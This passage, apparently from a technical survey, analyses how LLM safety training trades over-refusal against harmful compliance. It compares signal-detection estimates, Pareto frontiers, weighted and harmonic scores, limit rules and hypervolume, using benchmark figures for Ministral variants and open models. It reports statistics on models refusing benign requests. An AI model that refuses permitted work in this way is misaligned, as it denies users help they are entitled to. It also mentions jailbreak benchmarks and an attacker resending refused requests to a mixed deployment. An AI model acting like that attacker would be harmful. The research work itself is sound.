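Selecting hard prompts has this effect in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) used the models' internal representations to pick benign prompts close to the boundary between answering and refusing. In every model family, the average refusal rate was much higher on these prompts than on the OR-Bench pool. Values of d from different sets of prompts are therefore not comparable.

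### Dominance and the frontier

A developer can also compare operating points directly, without assuming normal distributions. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. For example, a candidate with 5% over-refusal and 3% harmful compliance dominates one with 8% and 3%. The undominated candidates form the Pareto frontier.

This frontier differs from the curve produced by varying one model's strictness. Along that curve, discrimination stays the same and every step that lowers one rate raises the other, so no point dominates another. A frontier across many models or recipes usually includes points from different curves, because each candidate has its own discrimination and threshold.

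As a result, a model can be on the frontier without discriminating well. For example, a model with d = 3 and t = 1.5 has rates of 6.7% for both over-refusal and harmful compliance, while one with d = 2 and t = 2.5 has 0.6% over-refusal and 69.1% harmful compliance. If these are the only two models tested, both are on the frontier. But if the developer loosened the first model to t = 2.5, it would have the same over-refusal rate as the second and only 30.9% harmful compliance, so the second would no longer be on the frontier.

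A model with high discrimination can still be dominated if its threshold is badly chosen, and a developer who discards it may lose the most promising training recipe in the set.

### The audit of 21 open models

The largest published set of such pairs for open models comes from Al Hasan and Biswas. They tested 21 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and regional models such as Jais (Middle East) and Teuken (Europe). They collected more than 7.1 million responses across four benchmarks. OR-Bench supplied 80,359 benign prompts and 655 toxic ones. They ran all models at temperature zero and used the prompt format each model's developers intended, where one existed.

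The near-zero correlation between the two rates (−0.032) comes from the OR-Bench results, and Al Hasan and Biswas take it to mean that the two errors are practically independent. They list five models as examples. The last column is an estimate from the formula for d, with all the assumptions that come with it:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | On the frontier of these five? | Estimated d |
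|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | Yes | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | Yes | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | Yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | No | 4.0 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | No | 1.4 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has lower harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates than Llama-3-8B and Airavata, so it dominates them. DeepSeek-R1-7B is on the frontier because it has the lowest over-refusal rate, and Falcon-3-7B because it has the lowest harmful-compliance rate.

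DeepSeek-R1-7B is on the frontier even though its estimated d of 3.3 is lower than the 4.0 of Llama-3-8B, which is off it. DeepSeek-R1-7B is there because it is extremely loose. If Qwen-2.5-7B were equally loose and kept its d, its harmful-compliance rate would be about 0.5%, compared with almost 30% for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

Falcon-3-7B has no estimate because the formula gives an infinite d when one rate is zero. Zero harmful answers out of 655 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, which would put d at 3.9 or higher. Qwen-2.5-7B's harmful-compliance rate of 0.16% is about one response out of 655, so one fewer harmful answer would have made it dominate Falcon-3-7B and removed Falcon-3-7B from the frontier. One more harmful answer would have lowered Qwen's d from 5.4 to 5.2.

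These estimates also depend on the labels. Cui and colleagues counted every answer to a toxic prompt as harmful compliance and measured a rate of 5.0% for Llama-3-8B. Using that rate would lower the model's d from 4.0 to about 2.9.

The frontier changes completely when all the models are included. The appendix gives rates for 22 models, one more than the text mentions. Qwen-2.5-32B, with 0.17% over-refusal and no harmful compliance, dominates all three models that were on the frontier when only five were compared. The only other model on the new frontier is Mistral-7B, with 0.04% over-refusal and 13.79% harmful compliance. It refused about 105 fewer of the 80,359 benign prompts than Qwen-2.5-32B did, but gave about 90 more harmful answers to the 655 toxic ones. Neither model dominates the other, although hardly any developer would accept Mistral-7B's trade-off.

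### Eight benchmarks and one refusal tendency

A much larger study seems to contradict the audit. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each model got one ability score per benchmark. A high score means refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and answering benign ones on OR-Bench's hard subset.

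The team then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data, looking for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why the scores rise and fall together. Three factors explained 77% of the variance, and the team calls the most relevant one refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, were at one end of this factor, with a correlation of 0.89 between them. OR-Bench's hard subset was at the other end, and its correlations with the two harmful sets were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests generally answered fewer benign ones, so the three benchmarks were largely measuring the same tendency to refuse.

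The number of factors is less certain than this result. Some statistical criteria favour three and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which is right. But the opposition between the benchmarks appears even when the analysis allows only one dimension, and also when they analyse individual prompts instead of benchmark scores.

There are two reasons not to take "one tendency" too literally. First, a correlation of −0.67 to −0.77 means the scores share about 45% to 59% of their variance, so many models could still do well or badly on both. Second, HarmBench seems to measure several things. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items. Statistical models with a single ability predicted held-out responses clearly worse than those with separate abilities for direct requests,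 requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, apparently without the copyright requests, so their set may be somewhat more uniform.

AdvBench, an older set of blunt harmful requests, didn't fit the pattern either. Its scores grouped with those on a set of health questions, in a factor the team calls contextual harm, and didn't show the same trade-off with over-refusal. Perhaps the AdvBench requests are so obviously harmful that a model can refuse them without being strict. The scoring method may also matter, since AdvBench and the health questions were the only two of the eight benchmarks that the team scored by matching phrases.

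### Why the two findings differ

Both findings can be true, because a near-zero correlation across models doesn't show that there is no trade-off. When each rate is converted with z, a change in strictness moves the two converted rates by equal amounts in opposite directions, while a change in discrimination, with c held fixed, moves them by equal amounts in the same direction. The correlation is therefore close to −1 if models differ mainly in strictness. It is close to +1 if they differ mainly in discrimination, because some models are then good at both tasks and others bad at both. A mixture of these differences can give a correlation of zero even though every model faces a trade-off.

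If strictness and discrimination vary independently, and r is the correlation between the converted rates, then:

share of the variation due to strictness = (1 − r) ÷ 2

A correlation of zero means that strictness accounts for half the variation. On this view, the audit should show more variation in discrimination than the psychometric study does.

The data in the audit's appendix reproduce the published correlation of −0.032 when Llama-3.3-70B, which also served as the main judge, is left out. Leaving out Airavata as well changes the correlation to about −0.40, so including this one model, which has very poor discrimination, obscures a moderate negative relationship among the rest. Other models also have unusual estimated values of d, around 3 or slightly below for Baichuan2, Jais, Silma and Teuken, and above 5 for all three Qwen-2.5 models.

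Keeping only models from developers that also appear in the psychometric study is a fairer test than dropping models because they weaken the correlation, which would strengthen it in almost any dataset. This rule removes nine models, including Airavata, Jais, Silma and Teuken, and leaves 12. The published type of correlation then goes from −0.03 to −0.43, and the correlation between converted rates from −0.16 to −0.58.

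| Models and benign prompts | Correlation between the two error rates | Estimated share due to strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas: 21 models, full OR-Bench | −0.16 | 58% |
| The same audit: 12 models from shared developers | −0.58 | 79% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues: 134 models, hard subset | −0.67 to −0.77 | 84% to 89% |
| Cui and colleagues: 32 models, hard subset | −0.89 | 95% |

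The shares are rough. The first two rows add half a response to each count so that zero rates don't become infinite when converted, the third uses ability scores instead of converted rates, and the last uses a correlation between rankings. With only 12 models, the −0.58 could easily be anywhere from about zero to −0.87. Still, the choice of models seems to explain a good part of the disagreement. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates its own test questions, found a similarly strong link between safety scores and over-refusal rates, with a rank correlation of 0.836.

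The benign prompts probably explain some of the rest. Cui and colleagues took their toxic prompts from OR-Bench, as did Al Hasan and Biswas, so apart from the labels, the harmful side can't account for much of the difference between −0.89 and −0.16. The benign prompts were very different, and the way Cui and colleagues selected their hard subset widens the gaps between strict and loose models.

In the benchmark's own figures, Mistral Large refused 1.4% of the full set and 9.7% of the hard subset, while Llama 2 70B refused 13.9% and 96.0%. Under the signal-detection model, the apparent danger of the hard prompts was therefore above that of the average prompt by 0.9 units for Mistral Large and 2.8 units for Llama 2 70B. This difference should be about the same for every model if the hard prompts simply look more dangerous. It is three times as large for Llama 2 70B, whose refusals probably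 helped to select the prompts. A strong negative correlation on the hard subset therefore results partly from how the subset was made.

The disagreement matters when combining the rates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, and the scores partly cancelled out. With 25 well-chosen prompts, they reproduced the models' ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench score, so that over-refusal counted in a model's favour, the correlation rose to 0.96. They consider only the reversed version coherent.

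They are right about measuring strictness, but a developer doesn't want to maximise strictness, since a model that refuses everything would score highest. In signal-detection terms, the score for refusing harmful requests is d − t and the score for answering benign ones is t, where d is discrimination and t is the threshold for refusing. Adding the two scores cancels t and leaves d. Under these assumptions, their average is closer to a measure of discrimination, even though it looks incoherent as a measure of a single refusal tendency. Discrimination is harder to estimate from a few prompts than strictness because models from the major developers differ less in it.

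## Ranking recipes by score, limit or frontier

A search program that has trained several candidates needs a rule for picking the best one, or at least for deciding which to keep. Ranking them by a single rate is simplest, but using harmful compliance alone would gradually move the search towards models that refuse everything.

A developer can combine both rates into a single score, limit one rate while minimising the other, or keep every candidate on the Pareto frontier. The same results can lead to different selections depending on the rule.

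### Four versions of Ministral

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Ministral-3-14B, a small open reasoning model: the original and one from each of three safety training systems. A3 trains on harmful requests paired with benign look-alikes, MAGIC trains the model against an attacker model, and ReSI searches for recipes automatically over several rounds.

The attack success rates below come from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model did not fully comply with, so it includes partial refusals.

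| Version of Ministral | Over-refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% | 85.15% |
| A3 | 9.6% | 20.35% |
| MAGIC | 16.4% | 8.85% |
| ReSI | 6.8% | 2.60% |

ReSI dominates A3 and MAGIC but not the original, which refused seven fewer of the 250 safe prompts. A gap that small could be chance.

ReSI had an advantage here because it trained on other requests from the WildJailbreak collection, but it also beat A3 and MAGIC on the other three harmful sets. One was X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns and that ReSI did not train on. It succeeded 27.67% of the time against ReSI, 78.62% against MAGIC and 95.60% against A3.

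Any sensible rule based on these two rates therefore ranks ReSI ahead of A3 and MAGIC. Choosing between A3 and MAGIC is harder because each is better on one rate.

### Weighted sums

The most common scalar score is a weighted sum:

score = h + w × o

Here h is the harmful-compliance rate (or the attack success rate) and o is the over-refusal rate. Lower scores are better. The weight w is how many points of harmful compliance the developer would accept to remove one point of over-refusal.

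With w = 1, MAGIC has a better (lower) score than A3, 25.25 against 29.95, but with w = 2, A3 is better, with 39.55 against 41.65. MAGIC's attack success rate is 11.5 points lower than A3's and its over-refusal rate is 6.8 points higher, so their order reverses at w = 11.5 ÷ 6.8, or about 1.7. The original model ranks above A3 only if w is above 11.6, and above ReSI only if w is above 29.5.

The swapping point also depends on which harmful prompts the developer uses. On HarmBench, MAGIC beats A3 by only 1.75 points (4.75% against 6.50%), so A3 wins whenever w is above about 0.26. On X-Teaming, MAGIC leads by 17 points, and A3 wins only when w is above 2.5. Two developers who both give the two rates equal weight would still choose differently if one tested on WildJailbreak, where MAGIC wins, and the other on HarmBench, where A3 does.

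### Where a weight could come from

A developer can pick w by intuition, but it is possible to derive it from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose that each harmful answer costs C_harm and each refusal of a benign request costs C_refusal. The average cost per request is then:

cost = p × h × C_harm + (1 − p) × o × C_refusal

The first term is the chance that a request is harmful and the model helps with it, multiplied by the cost of that error. The second term does the same for benign requests. Dividing everything by p × C_harm doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, and it leaves the weighted sum h + w × o with:

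w = (1 − p) × C_refusal ÷ (p × C_harm)

So over-refusal deserves more weight when harmful requests are rare, and less weight when each harmful answer is very costly. The table gives w for some invented values, and the version of Ministral that would win if ReSI didn't exist:

| Share of requests that are harmful | One harmful answer costs as much as 100 refusals | One harmful answer costs as much as 10,000 refusals |
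|---|---|---|
| 1% | w ≈ 1 (MAGIC) | w ≈ 0.01 (MAGIC) |
| 0.1% | w ≈ 10 (A3) | w ≈ 0.1 (MAGIC) |
| 0.01% | w ≈ 100 (original) | w ≈ 1 (MAGIC) |

When ReSI is included, it ranks first in every case except w ≈ 100, where the top-ranked model is the original, which complies with 85% of attacks.

This looks absurd, probably because XSTest's rates don't apply to real traffic. If, as in the earlier example, only 0.5% of benign requests resemble the hard prompts and the model almost never refuses the rest, a point of over-refusal on XSTest corresponds to 0.005 points on real traffic. The weight falls from 100 to 0.5, and ReSI ranks first again.

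The harmful side needs a similar correction. If only a tenth of harmful requests use disguises like those in WildJailbreak, and every version refuses the rest, the weight on over-refusal should be ten times as high.

C_harm and C_refusal are much harder to estimate than the shares, because C_harm averages over everything from crude insults to nerve agents. The formula is still useful because it splits a disagreement about w into disagreements about p, C_harm and C_refusal, and a developer can at least estimate p from its own traffic.

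### Averages that favour balance

Many researchers avoid choosing a weight by averaging the two success rates. Let a = 100 − o be the percentage of benign requests that the model answers, and let b = 100 − h be the percentage of harmful requests on which it gives no harmful help. The usual averages are:

- Arithmetic mean = (a + b) ÷ 2
- Geometric mean = √(a × b)
- Harmonic mean = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

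The arithmetic mean ranks candidates in the same order as a weighted sum with w = 1. The geometric and harmonic means give a lower score when a and b are far apart:

| Model | a | b | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, original | 96.0 | 14.85 | 55.4 | 37.8 | 25.7 |
| Ministral, A3 | 90.4 | 79.65 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Ministral, MAGIC | 83.6 | 91.15 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
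| Ministral, ReSI | 93.2 | 97.40 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of average makes almost no difference for the three trained versions, but it matters for lopsided models, which do well on one rate and badly on the other. A model that refuses everything gets 50 points from the arithmetic mean, only 5 fewer than the original Ministral, but zero from the geometric and harmonic means. That makes the geometric and harmonic means useful in an automated search, because early candidates may be very lopsided and the search could otherwise settle on one of them.

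HiveTrace uses the harmonic mean for this reason on its leaderboard of filters, which pass or block pieces of text. It takes the harmonic mean of the share of safe content that a filter passes and the share of harmful content that it catches. It then takes the harmonic mean of these scores across related datasets, so that good results on easy datasets can't hide a bad result on a hard one. For example, dataset scores of 95, 95 and 50 give about 73, while their arithmetic mean is 80. However, one small or badly labelled dataset can pull down the whole score.

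The harmonic mean can also rank two candidates when neither dominates the other. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. After supervised fine-tuning, their agent completed 49.72% of ordinary tasks and avoided harm in 66.30% of tests in which an apparently harmless task could lead to harm. Reinforcement learning then raised the first figure to 54.17% but lowered the second to 64.30%. The harmonic mean rose from 56.83 to 58.80, so the later agent is better by this measure.

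A developer who gives avoiding harm more than about 2.2 times as much weight as completing tasks would prefer the first agent. (Task completion isn't the opposite of over-refusal, because an agent can also fail a task through lack of skill, but the problem of combining two measures is the same.)

These averages have no explicit weight, but they weight safety against helpfulness implicitly, and the weight changes from model to model. Under the harmonic mean, an extra point of b raises the score (a ÷ b)² times as much as an extra point of a. This ratio is about 42 for the original Ministral, so one point of safety counts as much as 42 points of helpfulness. For MAGIC it is about 0.84. Under the geometric mean, the ratio is a ÷ b, which is about 6.5 for Ministral and 0.92 for MAGIC.

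A successful attack does the same damage whether the model refuses 4% or 16% of harmless questions. A formula that gives more weight to whichever rate is currently bad therefore doesn't reflect the actual harm from each error, though it makes sense to care more about that rate.

When both rates are low, all of these averages also change little even if one rate falls by a large proportion. If a model's over-refusal rate is 5%, cutting its harmful-compliance rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine out of ten harmful answers but raises each average by only about half a point. Cutting over-refusal from 5% to 4% raises the averages by about the same amount. Treating these two improvements as equal may be right for mild harms but is almost certainly wrong for severe ones.

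A product of scores can also serve as a training reward. For a task with a planted hazard, such as a fake login page, Kang and colleagues multiply task completion by safety, which is 0 if the agent triggers the hazard at any point and 1 otherwise. An agent earns nothing for completing the task unsafely, and it also loses reward by giving up on a task it could have finished safely.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each run it completes safely and 0 for any other run. If it completes half its runs and stays safe in half of them, its average reward is 0.5 when these are the same runs and 0 when they are different runs. Multiplying the completion and safety rates gives 0.25 in both cases. For chat models, harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates come from separate sets of prompts, so a developer can't check both on the same response.

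### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A prominent current scalar score is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is its own test of whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques.

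The index uses harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate. Artificial Analysis includes the harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would otherwise come first. It gives refusals more weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The company chose the harms that most concerned its industry partners, and left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as data privacy.

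If the mean is an ordinary weighted average, the score is:

score = v × (refusal rate on harmful requests) + (1 − v) × (compliance rate on harmless requests)

A score weighted towards refusals has v above one half. If every non-refusal counts as harmful compliance, the score ranks models in the same order as the weighted sum h + w × o, where w = (1 − v) ÷ v is below 1. On the Ministral results for WildJailbreak, any v above one half would put MAGIC ahead of A3.

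The company's reason for favouring refusals is sensible but leaves out how rare harmful requests are. In the cost formula, severe harms raise C_harm and so lower w, but users probably ask about severe harms least, which raises w. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the measured rates apply to real traffic, w is below 1 only if a harmful answer is more than about 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. That seems plausible for help with a biological weapon, and less so for help with a minor computer attack. As with XSTest, the harmless requests in the index are probably more alarming than ordinary ones, and correcting for that would make a lower w easier to defend.

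A weighted average also gives a good score to a model that refuses everything. With an illustrative v of 0.7, that model would score 70. A model that refused 55% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score only 68.2, even though it would be far more useful. With the harmonic mean, the model that refuses everything would score zero.

To simulate a motivated attacker, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This is realistic, since anyone can download an open model and run it without filters. But a researcher can't attribute a difference between two scores to the training recipe, because it may come from the filters around a proprietary model.

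### Limit rules

A limit rule avoids putting both errors on one scale. The developer minimises one rate among the candidates whose other rate stays below a bound:

minimise h, subject to o ≤ L

L is the highest over-refusal rate the developer will accept. The search can instead minimise over-refusal while keeping harmful compliance below a fixed level.

Limits are easier to discuss than weights. A manager may not know how many refusals are as bad as one successful attack, but may be quite sure that users will leave if the assistant refuses more than 5% of borderline questions. Similarly, a regulator or a company's safety team could set a maximum harmful-compliance rate for a serious category of harm and leave the rest to the engineers. Setting a limit requires a value judgment, but others can see what that judgment is.

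The main weakness of a limit is that a small change in it can greatly change the attack success rate of the chosen recipe. Among the Ministral versions without ReSI, if L is 9.6%, the rule picks A3, which has an attack success rate of about 20%. If L is 9.5%, A3 is excluded and the rule picks the original, which has an attack success rate of 85%. This 0.1-point difference is smaller than the 0.4-point effect of a single XSTest prompt. Measurement noise matters a lot near the limit, because a candidate whose true rate is exactly at the limit will pass about half the time.

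The rule also doesn't reward reducing over-refusal below the limit. With L = 10%, a candidate with 9% over-refusal ranks above one with 1% if its attack success rate is even slightly lower. A search will therefore tend to select candidates with over-refusal close to the limit. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the rule doesn't determine which is closest to acceptable unless the developer adds a way to rank the violations.

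**Losses over several rounds.** ReSI uses a limit rule with three conditions, which Zheng and colleagues call a Pareto gate. A new model passes if:

- its attack success rate is lower than the current model's
- its benign compliance is at least that of the initial model, minus a tolerance ε
- its instruction following is at least that of the initial model, minus ε

ReSI then picks the passing model that reduces attack success the most. Despite the name, this is not a frontier rule, because a passing model can refuse more benign prompts than the current model and so not dominate it, and because ReSI keeps only one model per round.

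Comparing each new model with the initial model limits the total rise in over-refusal to ε on the validation prompts, however many rounds the search runs. If the search instead compared each model with its immediate predecessor and tolerated a rise of 2 points each time, every round would look acceptable, but the over-refusal rate could go from 4% to 14% in five rounds.

A relative limit depends on the starting model's over-refusal rate. Safin-1, another model in the ReSI experiments, had an over-refusal rate of 11.6% on XSTest before training and 14.4% afterwards. A fixed maximum of 10% would have rejected both versions.

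Safin-1 also shows how a limit rule and a score can disagree. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 2.10% to 0.35%, but over-refusal rose by more than that, so with equal weights the original has the better (lower) score, 13.70 against 14.75. However, attack success fell from 82% to 6% on H-CoT, which attacks a model's reasoning and wasn't used in ReSI's training. With H-CoT as the attack measure and equal weights, the new version would score much better. The original scores better with WildJailbreak only because it could already resist most of those attacks.

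Limits protect only the measures they cover. After ReSI, Ministral's score for following instructions, one of the protected abilities, fell by 1.7 points. Its scores on two unprotected tests fell further, by 5.1 points on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 3.3 points on a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro). These are single runs, and A3's scores on both tests also fell, so the missing limits may not be the cause. But the gate would have allowed even a much larger loss of knowledge or reasoning.

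### Frontier rules and hypervolume

A frontier rule keeps every undominated candidate and leaves the choice among them for later. When the candidates are the original Ministral and its A3 and MAGIC versions, all three are on the frontier. Adding the ReSI version removes A3 and MAGIC from the frontier.

A search still needs a measure of how much a new candidate helps. A common one is hypervolume, which for two rates is an area. The developer picks a reference point that is bad on both rates, such as 20% over-refusal and 100% attack success. Each candidate dominates the rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

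To calculate it, sort the candidates by over-refusal and cut the area into vertical strips. In each strip, the height is 100 minus the lowest attack success rate available at that level of over-refusal:

| Over-refusal range | Lowest attack success available | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 9.6 | 85.15 (original) | 5.6 × 14.85 = 83.2 |
| 9.6 to 16.4 | 20.35 (A3) | 6.8 × 79.65 = 541.6 |
| 16.4 to 20 | 8.85 (MAGIC) | 3.6 × 91.15 = 328.1 |

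The total hypervolume is about 953. Adding ReSI gives two strips. The original covers over-refusal from 4.0 to 6.8 (2.8 × 14.85 = 41.6), and ReSI covers 6.8 to 20 (13.2 × 97.40 = 1,285.7). The total rises to about 1,327, so a search that rewards added hypervolume would score ReSI at 374.

Unlike a weighted sum, this reward depends on what the search has already found. With no other candidates, MAGIC would add 328. It adds 41 if the original and A3 are already there, and nothing once the search has found ReSI. This encourages the search to try something different instead of making small variations on its best recipe. But every dominated candidate earns zero, whether it misses the frontier narrowly or by a wide margin. One fix is to rank dominated candidates in layers by removing the frontier, finding the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeating.

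The choice of reference point affects hypervolume much as weights affect a score. If the developer moves the reference point from 20% to 100% over-refusal, the hypervolume that MAGIC adds to the original and A3 rises from 41 to 961, because its low attack success rate now counts over a much wider range of over-refusal rates. The hypervolume that A3 adds to the original and MAGIC stays at 441, so the change moves MAGIC ahead of A3.

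Hypervolume can also give more credit to a less valuable improvement. With the reference point at 20% and 100%, reducing ReSI's attack success rate from 2.6% to zero would add about 34 to the hypervolume, while reducing its over-refusal rate by one percentage point, from 6.8% to 5.8%, would add about 83. Few developers would consider the second change more than twice as valuable as the first. A developer can correct for this by rescaling the rates before calculating the hypervolume, but choosing the scale is again a judgment about what matters.

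The share of candidates on the frontier also grows with the number of measures. If 100 candidates have random, independent scores, about 5 will be undominated on two measures, 14 on three and 28 on four. Kang and colleagues' FATE, a training method for tool-using agents, filters for undominated results on four measures: security, usefulness, over-refusal and the validity of the agent's sequence of actions.

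The Ministral results show the same effect. If GPQA-Diamond counts as a third measure, ReSI no longer dominates either A3 or MAGIC, because it scores the lowest of the four on that test. A3 leads ReSI there by half a point, which is one question.

### Candidates that a weighted sum never picks

Some candidates are on the frontier but can't win under a weighted sum, whatever the weight. Suppose there are three:

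| Candidate | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 14% |
| C | 20% | 2% |

None of the three recipes dominates another. B beats A only if 14 + 10w is less than 20 + 2w, which requires a weight w below 0.75. B beats C only if 14 + 10w is less than 2 + 20w, which requires w above 1.2. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never has the lowest score.

A graph with over-refusal on the horizontal axis and harmful compliance on the vertical axis shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Minimising the sum means sliding this line outwards from the corner where both rates are zero until it touches a candidate. At 10% over-refusal, the line from A to C passes through 12% harmful compliance. B has 14% at the same over-refusal rate, so it lies above that line, in a dent in the frontier, and the sliding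 line always touches A or C first.

A limit rule can select a candidate in a dent in the frontier. For example, it selects B if the developer allows at most 10% over-refusal. The harmonic mean can also select a candidate in a shallow dent because it favours balance. It would choose B if B's harmful-compliance rate were 12.5%, but the arithmetic mean still wouldn't.

Missing B may not matter much in practice, because a developer could do better by mixing A and C. If a random 4/9 of requests go to C and the rest go to A, the average rates are:

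- Over-refusal: 5/9 × 2% + 4/9 × 20% = 10%
- Harmful compliance: 5/9 × 20% + 4/9 × 2% = 12%

The mixture dominates B. By changing the proportions, the developer can reach any point on the straight line between A and C.

The calculation holds only if people ask once. An attacker who gets a refusal from C can resend the request until it goes to A. With enough attempts, the mixture's harmful-compliance rate rises to at least A's 20%. Assigning each user permanently to one model would help, although a determined attacker could open several accounts. Honest users would also find it odd that the assistant answers a question for one person and refuses it for another. So B could still be the better product, even though a weighted-sum search would have discarded it.

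Dents may be uncommon in ordinary trade-offs. In the signal-detection model with equal widths, the curve produced by changing strictness has no dents. Dents can appear when a search has tried only a few recipes, or when the candidates differ in discrimination as well as strictness.

### One number or a frontier

The best argument for a single number is that a search has to make decisions. Training runs are expensive, and by default ReSI advances only two recipes from short trials to full training. A scalar score puts all candidates in order, so the program can always pick which ones to advance and check whether the latest change helped. It also distinguishes between weak candidates. An improvement from 40 to 60 suggests that the search is on the right track, even if the best candidate so far scored 90. Added hypervolume would be zero for both if the best candidate dominates them.

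A single number also makes it easier to compare results from different teams. Artificial Analysis can put dozens of models in one list, where a developer can see whether a new model ranks higher than the previous one. But two frontiers often cross, with one team ahead for strict models and the other for loose ones, so the frontiers alone don't give a ranking. Hypervolume would give one, but only if both teams used the same reference point.

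However, the comparison is valid only for people who accept the weight. The operator of a homework helper for children and a company that sells tools to security researchers should not use the same w. If both pick a model from the same index, at least one will probably get a worse model than it could have. A frontier preserves the operating points, so each can weigh harmful compliance against over-refusal for itself instead of accepting a weight chosen by the builders of the search.

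Supporters of a single number could fairly reply that the frontier only postpones the decision. A developer has to release one model, so someone must still weigh harmful compliance against over-refusal, perhaps less carefully than if they had written down a weight. Hypervolume also requires this judgment, as the two reference points for Ministral showed.

Postponing the decision is still useful if a developer starts the search without knowing how harmful each kind of error is. It may later learn from real traffic that alarming but harmless questions are more common than expected, or from an incident that attacks do more damage. With a frontier, it can then switch to another candidate it has already trained.

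The second argument for a frontier is that it preserves variety. Ranking by a scalar score could discard a candidate that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well but is far too strict, even though it may be the best starting point for the next round. A frontier rule would usually keep it, because few candidates have a lower harmful-compliance rate. Keeping the ten best-scoring candidates instead of one can preserve some variety, but those ten may all be slight variations on the same recipe.

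Storing both rates for every candidate takes almost no extra work and gives a scalar search some of the same flexibility. HiveTrace, for example, keeps the two error rates separate until the last step of its calculation. A developer who later changes w can recalculate every score in seconds. But the search will already have used its training budget near the recipes the old weight favoured, and recalculating can't provide results for recipes the search never tried.

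## Training methods that lower one rate or both

A developer can change a model's training examples, their proportions, the reward, and the kind of answer that training treats as ideal. Most of these changes make the model refuse more often or less often. Fewer make it better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, and those are the most important to find in a search over training recipes, because a system prompt can easily adjust how strict the model is.

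The values of d in this section are rough estimates from published rates and can be compared only between models tested on the same prompts. If both rates change but d stays about the same, the training method has mostly changed how strict the model is.

### Refusal examples and what comes with them

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added harmful requests with safe answers to an ordinary set of training instructions. A small number of these examples made the models much safer, but adding many more made them refuse harmless requests. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues reported that this becomes a problem at about 2,000 examples.

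Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied the same training method to newer models. They mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals written by GPT-4o. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 5% of 938 harmful prompts but refused 66% of 1,319 benign prompts from OR-Bench.

Refusals of harmful requests and of benign look-alikes rose together during training, as one would expect if the model were mainly becoming stricter. Some ordinary requests were affected too. Lu and colleagues found that the probability of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% during training.

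### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Nobody in these experiments trained the model to refuse harmless requests. The refusals spread because every training example changes parameters that the model also uses for other prompts. Lu and colleagues describe the effect of one training step roughly like this:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is the harmful request in the training example and x′ is another request. K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its parameters. If K is large, a training step that teaches the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

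Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 benign look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes was high throughout training, so the refusal examples kept increasing refusals of the look-alikes without teaching the model to treat the two groups differently. The estimate is fairly crude because it uses few prompts and covers only the first token of the response.

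*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains the same problem through the content of the requests. Suppose a model is trained to refuse the request "help me create a fake testimonial video in which actors endorse my product as genuine users". Most parts of the request are harmless, including "help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product". The model learns to associate these with refusal too, and Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

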